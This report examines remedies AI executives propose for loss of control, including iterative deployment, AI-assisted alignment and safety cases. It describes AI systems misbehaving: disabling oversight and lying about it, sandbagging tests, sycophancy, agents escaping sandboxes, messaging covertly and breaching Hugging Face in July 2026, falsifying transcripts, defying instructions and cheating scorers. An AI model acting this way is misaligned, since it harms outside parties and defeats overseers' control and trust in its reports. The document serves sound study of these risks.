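# The remedies AI executives offer in public for loss of control of AI

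## What loss of control means and how a proposed remedy can be tested

Loss of control of AI means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Since 2023 the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems have discussed this risk publicly. When asked what would prevent it, they name several remedies: releasing models in steps and learning from each release, using AI to supervise AI, looking inside models to see how they work, publishing models for open scrutiny, building AI that seeks the truth, promising to stop at a danger point, requiring licences, and creating an international agency. Since 2026 they have also proposed a slower pace of development with outside evaluators inside the companies.

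Some of these remedies are research programmes, some are proposals for laws, and a few have only been mentioned in speeches. Judging them requires a clear idea of what they should prevent and questions that apply to all of them.

### What counts as loss of control

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the report, which reviews the research.

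The second half of that definition excludes failures that people can fix by switching the system off and repairing the damage, such as a chatbot insulting a customer or a coding program deleting the wrong folder. Those are reliability problems. Bengio and colleagues also set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that their own control weakens, without any system working against them. They focus on the active kind, in which a system conceals what it does, disables monitoring or resists shutdown. Most of the executives' remedies also address the active kind.

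Loss of control differs from misuse. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they class loss of control as a malfunction. When a criminal has a model write a fraudulent email, the model does what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user. In a loss of control, the system usually does what neither its developer nor its user wants. A safeguard against one may therefore do nothing about the other. A model that refuses to help anyone build a weapon may still hide its actions from the people supervising it, and a model that obeys every instruction will also obey a terrorist. The two problems would overlap if someone deliberately built or instructed a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of it.

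On this account, loss of control requires three things at once. The system must have the necessary capabilities, such as planning over long periods, deceiving its overseers, recognising when it is being tested and copying itself to other machines. It must have a propensity to use them against human control. And people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, for instance with access to cloud computers and permission to run code or move money. The same model would pose very different risks in a customer service chat and in a program with free access to a data centre.

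Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, though these capabilities were improving. That evidence predates the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous systems breached Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for AI developers. Experts disagree widely about what will happen. Some hold that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think human extinction is plausible. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%, as Scribner (2026) reports in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*.

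### Frontier models, agents and training by reward

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question, whereas older systems did a single job. Developers build a network of simple connected units and feed it enormous amounts of text, images and other data, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce errors. Nobody writes out the resulting behaviour as rules, and Bengio and colleagues note that even the developers often cannot explain it or predict how it will fail.

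An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using the internet, over many steps. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it.

Part of the training works by reward. The model produces an answer or a course of action, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the score is only a proxy for what the developers want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct without becoming correct more often, because the evaluators rewarded answers that looked right to them.

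An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its score is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, going to that spot had earned exactly the same reward as fetching the coin.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. Neither word implies malice or awareness. The coin agent was misaligned but harmless. The worry is about far more capable agents with the same defect. Some early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that the scoring rewards by mistake. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism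 and, when confronted, made false statements about having done so. These situations were staged and the instruction was pointed, so the tests show that models can behave this way but provide little evidence of how often they would do it unprompted.

### The speakers and their posts

Whether speakers can carry out the remedy they propose depends on their position. A chief executive can hold back a model. A division head can do so only as far as a superior allows, and a chair or scientific adviser can only argue for it.

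Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Both co-founded the company. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* gives Altman's title in September 2026, and The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* gives Brockman's in November. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He still held that post on 2 December 2026, when VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, covered the statements leading AI companies had issued on 30 November.

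Of these executives, Demis Hassabis has seen his role change most. He co-founded the research laboratory DeepMind in 2010, Google bought it four years later, and he ran it until August 2026. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations, including the development of Google's Gemini models. When Hassabis named a remedy in 2023, he was in charge of the laboratory that would have to apply it. He says he has since handed over day-to-day responsibility to concentrate on "the big picture".

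Three of the speakers are from Microsoft. Satya Nadella is chairman and chief executive (Microsoft, May 2026). Brad Smith, who appears in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of a 22 November interview, is president and vice chair. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, is chief executive of Microsoft AI.

Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in 2023 and led it as chief executive. In February 2026 he merged it into his rocket company SpaceX, where he is also chief executive, as Lagatta reported in *Elon Musk merges SpaceX, xAI to build space data centers*. The AI business has since been renamed SpaceXAI, according to Finance.ua's *xAI теперь официально становится SpaceXAI* (2026), though many people still call it xAI. Mark Zuckerberg spoke as founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook. Yann LeCun spoke as Meta's chief AI scientist, a post he has since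 left, and disagreed with most of the others about whether the danger was real.

### Five questions for every remedy

1. What exactly did the speaker promise?
2. By what mechanism would the remedy prevent loss of control?
3. What must be true for that mechanism to work?
4. Did the company keep to it when it became costly?
5. What do the company's own researchers say about it?

A fire drill shows how these tests work. Suppose the manager of an office tower tells her tenants that they are safe because the building holds drills. When they ask for details, she promises two drills a year on every floor, with the evacuation times posted in the lobby. Tenants can check whether that happens, which they couldn't do with "we take fire safety seriously." Drills help because people who have walked the route before find it faster in smoke. They don't prevent fires, and they help only if the alarm sounds,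 the stairs are passable and people behave in a real fire roughly as they did in the drill. If a large tenant then asks to skip the spring drill because it falls in the busiest week of the year, the manager's answer reveals more about her promise than its wording did. The fire warden, meanwhile, may think that drills work well up to the tenth floor but that everyone above it needs sprinklers. The drills are still a good idea, and the tenants now know how much protection to expect from them.

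"If we can't align it we should not build it," Suleyman told the news outlet Axios, as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). This is a rule about what companies ought to do. To be a promise, it would have to specify who decides whether a model is aligned, what test they would use, and what happens to an expensive half-trained model that fails.

A remedy has to hold back a system's capabilities, change its propensities or limit the opportunities people give it. Slower development holds back capabilities, and alignment research tries to change propensities. Companies limit opportunities when they restrict an agent's access to files, code and the internet, or require a person's approval before certain actions. Suleyman calls setting enforceable limits "containment", and in January 2026 he argued that it has to come before alignment. Without it, he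 said, alignment is little more than "asking nicely", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026). Licences and international agencies affect models only indirectly, by making companies do one of these three things.

Many remedies assume that tests reveal how a model will behave in use. This is hard to check because a model may recognize a test and have a reason to behave differently during it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would bring restrictions.

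A remedy can put a company at a disadvantage with both rivals and customers. All companies would benefit if they all slowed down, but one that pauses alone risks falling behind, which Scribner describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Customers want agents that can read their email and use the internet, so tighter limits make the product less useful. A promise that has never required a company to give anything up is weak evidence that the company will keep it later.

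A company's researchers see internal models and failed experiments that outsiders do not. They are also employees, often with a financial stake, and they disagree among themselves, so their views are evidence but not conclusive. Their most useful remarks tend to be about the limits of their own methods. Anthropic, for example, restricts what its agents can reach, and its engineering staff write that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions. An outside critic could have guessed this, but the claim carries more weight coming from people who build the restrictions.

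The list leaves out motive because a remedy can work even if it suits the company proposing it, and sincerity does not guarantee that it will.

### Why a public remedy and a research judgement can differ

An executive and a researcher at the same company may give different but honest accounts of the same remedy, partly because the executive's remarks may be shortened in the press. In the interview with Axios, Suleyman also said that companies should stop developing models they cannot reliably control, which fits his view from January that control comes first. But The News International put his line about alignment beneath its headline, and someone who read only that line would think alignment was enough.

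The audience also affects how a remedy is described. A senator or a television viewer wants to know whether anyone has the problem under control, while readers of a research paper want to know under which conditions a method failed. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers are developing potentially promising ways to address the causes of misalignment, but also that it remains unclear whether existing lines of research will suffice as systems grow more capable. Both statements are true, but an executive with thirty seconds to speak will probably use the first, and a scientist reviewing a grant will dwell on the second.

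The most common confusion arises because the same sentence can express a hope, a plan or a result. "AI will help us keep AI safe" can mean that the speaker expects this to happen, that the company has set aside staff and computing power for it, or that someone has measured it. Each needs different evidence. A hope needs an argument, a plan needs a record of the company carrying it out, and a result needs an experiment that other people can check. The speaker may know which he means, but a legislator who mistakes a hope for a result may conclude that no law is necessary.

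## Releasing models in steps and learning from use

Iterative deployment means releasing successive models to the public and using what people learn from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI is its chief advocate among AI companies. Each step is also a product launch, which is ordinary business for OpenAI, and the approach requires little sacrifice from the company until it observes a reason to hold a model back.

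### OpenAI's case for gradual release

The founding statement of this approach is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company proposed to deploy less powerful versions of AGI systems first, to minimise situations in which developers have "one shot to get it right". It distrusted planning from theory because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also argued that a gradual transition would give the public and lawmakers time to see what the systems do and to write rules while the stakes were low. OpenAI repeated this last point in *Our approach to AI safety*.

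Altman made the same argument in person. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI wanted to make its mistakes while the stakes were low. At the TED conference in April 2025 he said the way to learn how to build safe systems was to release them and gather feedback.

In the 2023 plan, OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted, for example because releases were helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race. It named no measurement that would show the shift. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 blog essay, compares the plan to a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI also said it was already growing more cautious. But OpenAI profits from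 releasing models, and it kept for itself the decision about when releasing them becomes too dangerous.

By March 2025, OpenAI had set out a theory behind this argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. In that case, developers could learn little about AGI from today's models and could only practise by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and so believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. This works only if successive models are alike in the ways that matter for safety, and OpenAI called insights from earlier models only "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

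OpenAI's example of the older thinking was GPT-2, a text generator that it initially withheld in 2019 for fear of malicious use. Miles Brundage, formerly the company's policy lead, accused OpenAI of "rewriting" history, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions between February and November 2019, and Brundage argued that this gradual release already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* also covers his argument. His account of the history is more accurate than OpenAI's. He granted in his posts on X that publishing the whole model at once would probably have done no harm, but said that nobody could have known this beforehand.

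He was more worried about the burden of proof. He wrote that if people who raise a concern need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company slows down, it will keep shipping by default. He thought this was a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. OpenAI's post ends by inviting feedback from people who disagree with it. The passage about GPT-2 is still on the company's website.

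### Why public use finds failures that tests miss

A developer releases a model, usually after testing it and often with limits on who may use it. The developer then looks for failures through user complaints, outside researchers' published findings, and automatic filters that scan the traffic for signs of trouble. When a failure turns up, engineers can withdraw the model, retrain it or tighten its permissions, and they can turn the failure into a test that every later model must pass. Then they release again and repeat the process. If all goes well, the developer eventually has a far more capable system with fewer unexpected behaviors.

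The strength of this method is the sheer number of uses. Suppose a model misbehaves in some particular way with probability *p* each time someone uses it. It gets through one use without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent uses with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses, the formula gives these values:

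| Number of uses | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 1% |
| 1 million | about 10% |
| 10 million | about 63% |
| 30 million | about 95% |
| 100 million | over 99.99% |

A company that runs 100,000 tests before release will almost certainly miss this failure. ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count in April 2025, reaches 100 million uses very quickly. Even if a model passes all 100,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 33,000 (at 95% confidence), which would produce about 3,000 failures in 100 million uses.

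All this helps only if failures are visible, if people can recover from them, and if they are as likely under observation as elsewhere.

The formula counts all the failures that happen, but a developer learns only from the ones somebody notices. People notice an insulting answer at once but may never notice a small flaw in a long computer program, and failures are even harder to detect when a model conceals what it has done. If people notice only one failure in a thousand, the chance of catching the rare failure in 100 million uses drops from near certainty to about 1%, the same as in laboratory testing.

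Recovery matters because each lesson comes from a failure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million uses should happen about ten times in 100 million. That does little harm if the failure is a rude reply. But if it is a system copying itself to computers its developer cannot reach, there may be no next release in which to apply the lesson. By 2025, OpenAI had stopped relying on learning from release for the gravest risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among the criteria for preparing in advance. A model that reaches the policy's "High" capability level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too.

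The remaining assumption is the hardest to check. If a model misbehaves only when it has an opportunity that the current release does not give it, then *p* is zero in every use anyone observes, and the formula gives zero however large *n* becomes. This can happen even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone. A chatbot without access to a company's servers cannot misuse them, and a billion harmless conversations reveal little about what the same model would do with an administrator's password. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the assumption even harder to check.

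### A fault that users found: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed poor ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Users posted examples online, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version. It published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, and promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let such problems block a launch.

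Learning from use worked in this case because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, anyone who read the answers could see it, and the company still had the old model and could bring it back. The company used what it learned from the failure in its tests for later models.

This episode supports the method less than it first seems to, for two reasons. First, the fault was common enough to find without hundreds of millions of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and its other measurements looked good, so it went ahead. Second, learning from use was part of the cause. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

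### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The most serious failure so far happened in testing, before any release. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Instead, the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

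METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that there were roughly 1,200 agents on the shared message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

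The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most of them already had the right answers by illegitimate means, but they inferred that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

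METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it marks in the text. METR looked mostly at the week from 7 July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts. It describes these agents as often unreliable, so its counts are good estimates. It did not check OpenAI's own report.

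According to that report, on 12 May, during training, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. More notes followed, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw signs of both. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff took the affected service offline and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

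The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered its part when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, also emphasizes signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

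Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations.

### What stepwise release could have taught

The model chiefly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so public release could not have revealed this behaviour in it. Earlier releases did teach general lessons. Developers have long known that models cheat on tasks when cheating earns a higher score. OpenAI had also built safeguards for its public products that would have helped, but it did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its system for monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act, would have alerted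 its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

In the same investigation, OpenAI repeated the test with the software and standing instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT, and the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. That is good for ChatGPT's users, but anyone who estimated the model's danger from the behaviour of the public product could have underestimated it by two orders of magnitude.

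The formula treats 1,200 agents as 1,200 independent trials, and the incident also broke that assumption. Once the agents could communicate, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, and some agents that had hesitated went ahead when another told them to. Such failures come in clusters, and a long run of days without failures is little help in predicting the size of the first cluster. It was also harder to see what the agents had done. METR found that they had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

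In the two months before the break-in, the first steps of the loop were in place. Staff saw agents misbehave, and engineers made corrections. But the corrections fixed individual holes in the software, while the models remained inclined to look for new ones. OpenAI's retrospective analysis found that unauthorised communication between agents had grown more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype. So the failure rate was rising while the company patched individual failures. More observations would have been of limited use, because OpenAI had no one with both the authority and the obligation to stop the tests in response to them.

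### From learning by release to safety cases

On 20 July 2026, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published a defence of iterative deployment based on a different episode. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had given some employees access to the model, and they saw failures that the company's tests had missed. In one case the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the rules of the public contest it was working on told entrants to post on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted its results on GitHub.

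OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads whole sequences of actions and can interrupt them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes, surely rightly, that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

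OpenAI could not fully undo the leak, even in this mild case. It quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries built on it. The leaked material was a clever training method and did no damage, but a password or dangerous code would have been just as hard to recall.

The meaning of "deployment" had also changed. In 2023 it meant releasing models to the public, and in the July 2026 post it meant limited use by employees under a monitor. Limited use makes failures easier to contain but loses most of the statistical advantage of public release. If 1,000 employees each used a model ten times a day for a month, the 300,000 uses would have about a 3% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses. If tasks lasted for days, there would be even fewer uses. Restricted release reveals common failures, such as those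 OpenAI found, but leaves rare ones to be discovered later.

In August OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of increasingly capable AI were growing. It tightened its safeguards at every stage of training and extended its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If the 30-minute rule had applied on 27 June, the on-call staff would have had to stop the run.

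OpenAI proposed a larger change on 28 September. Under its proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers would need structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe for a given setting. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries; OpenAI mentions aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to decisions about developing models as well as deploying them.

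A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "no agent in this training run can reach the open internet". It then breaks the claim into parts and gives evidence for each. The evidence might include a list of every service the agents can contact, the results of a test in which a team of attackers tried to get out, and a record of how quickly the alarms went off. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest part. An engineer writing such a case on 6 July would have had to explain why agents that had found a way out in May and again in June would not find another.

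OpenAI's guidelines are meant to ensure that someone looks for weaknesses in the case. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague who did not help write the case prepares a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company should publish its findings.

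This reverses the burden of proof that Brundage complained about. Under iterative deployment the next step goes ahead unless somebody has seen a reason to stop, whereas with a safety case the work stops until somebody has given a convincing reason to continue. Experience from earlier models becomes one kind of evidence among several. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company also calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has a settled way to predict. In the previous section's terms, this was a plan and not yet a result. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and frequent critic of the company, was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought that carrying them out fully would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of existing practice.

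By November OpenAI had turned some of this into procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sandboxes, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company now holds that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it attributes its slower releases, including the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, to the stricter requirements. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive levels of capability. They want the first demonstration to concern monitorability, which is how well people or other models can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. Their reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have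 grown more capable. If that trend continues, developers will learn less from each new release than from the one before.

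## Using AI to align smarter AI

If a model's work becomes too complex for people to check, another AI model could help them check it. In July 2023 OpenAI based its plan for superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, on this idea. The company admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to steer such a system or stop it from going rogue. Its existing methods relied on people scoring a model's answers, and people cannot reliably score work that is too complex for them.

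### The Superalignment pledge and what became of it

OpenAI aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human. It planned to run this system on vast amounts of computing power and use its work to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave itself four years and put Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, in charge of a new team. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

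The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its wider research.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, draws on interviews with half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They all said the team never received anything close to 20%. Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budgets. The sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the shortage had existed from the start or grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

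OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. After Leike criticised the company in public, Altman and Brockman thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones, which is close to the argument for iterative deployment.

The pledge was also hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how it would count the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth. OpenAI's announcement said it expected many teams to contribute, so it might have counted their work too. The promise was also for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and if the total had later grown tenfold, the same amount would have been only 2% of it. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions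 for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%, which is hard to interpret for this reason. Still, OpenAI had called this team its main research bet on the problem, and by Kahn's account the team asked for chips and did not get them.

### The promise since 2024

The idea moved to Anthropic along with some of the people. Leike now works on automated alignment research there, as does Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) lists among the researchers who left OpenAI. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that once its Claude models are better at alignment research than the best humans, it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. Anthropic has run experiments to see how realistic this hope is.

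OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the original plan's four-year deadline. This target is for AI research in general, so OpenAI could meet it with a system that mostly makes models more capable. The company already uses models to help train others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised how GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, which saved its researchers several weeks. Post-training is the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of data. But in this case a stronger model helped to train a weaker one, while the alignment plan needs weaker models to help align stronger ones.

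### How one model would help to align the next

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. It describes the plan as a chain of agents. People begin with Agent 0, which they have good reason to trust. Agent 0 helps them align the somewhat more capable Agent 1, which then helps with Agent 2, and so on.

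At each step the trusted agent can supervise the new agent, for example by pointing out errors in its answers so that a person can score them properly. It can also test the new agent by searching for situations in which it misbehaves, and devise training methods and data to correct what the tests found. People and agents then combine the evidence to estimate the chance that the new agent is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk is low enough, the new agent joins the workforce.

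Much of this depends on scalable oversight, which means methods for people or weaker AI systems to supervise AI whose work they could not check unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges which is right. Another breaks a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI also proposed to test its techniques by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the techniques detected them.

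The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains why using AI to align smarter AI might succeed where people working alone would fail. A safe system that matches the best human alignment researchers is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, and is probably much easier. Once people have such a system, they can run many copies of it at high speed. Without it, he fears, AI would speed up the work that makes models more capable while a small number of slow humans did the safety work.

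### Weak teachers and strong students

Nobody can yet test these methods on a superintelligence, so researchers study a scaled-down version of the problem. In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team published *Weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a weak model stands in for humans and a stronger one for the superintelligence they would have to supervise. The weak model labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and researchers train the strong model on those labels. The strong model may learn to copy the weak model's mistakes. Ideally, it infers the intended task from the labels and uses its greater knowledge to do that task better than the weak model could.

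The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's score, "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% on the test, the student scores 72%, and the ceiling is 84%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 24 points, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse.

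Researchers need correct labels to calculate the ceiling. They have them in these experiments because people can already solve the problems, but they often would not have them for problems given to a superintelligence. They would have to choose the method that worked best on problems people can check and trust it to work on the others. A high PGR also shows only that the student gives correct answers on the test, which a scheming model might also do.

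In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave this problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They set up nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own sandbox and access to a shared forum for findings and a server that returned a PGR for every attempt. The teacher was a model with half a billion weights, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

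Some of their methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. That alone gave a PGR of 0.68.

The results carried over only partly to new settings. With the agents' best method, the student reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, but another successful method worsened the coding results. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems, they could not distinguish the improvement from chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) attributes this partly to the simplicity of the trial, but also warns that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored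 the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved from this stand-in problem to actual misbehaviour. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct a small open model.

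Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. They were not allowed to train the model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

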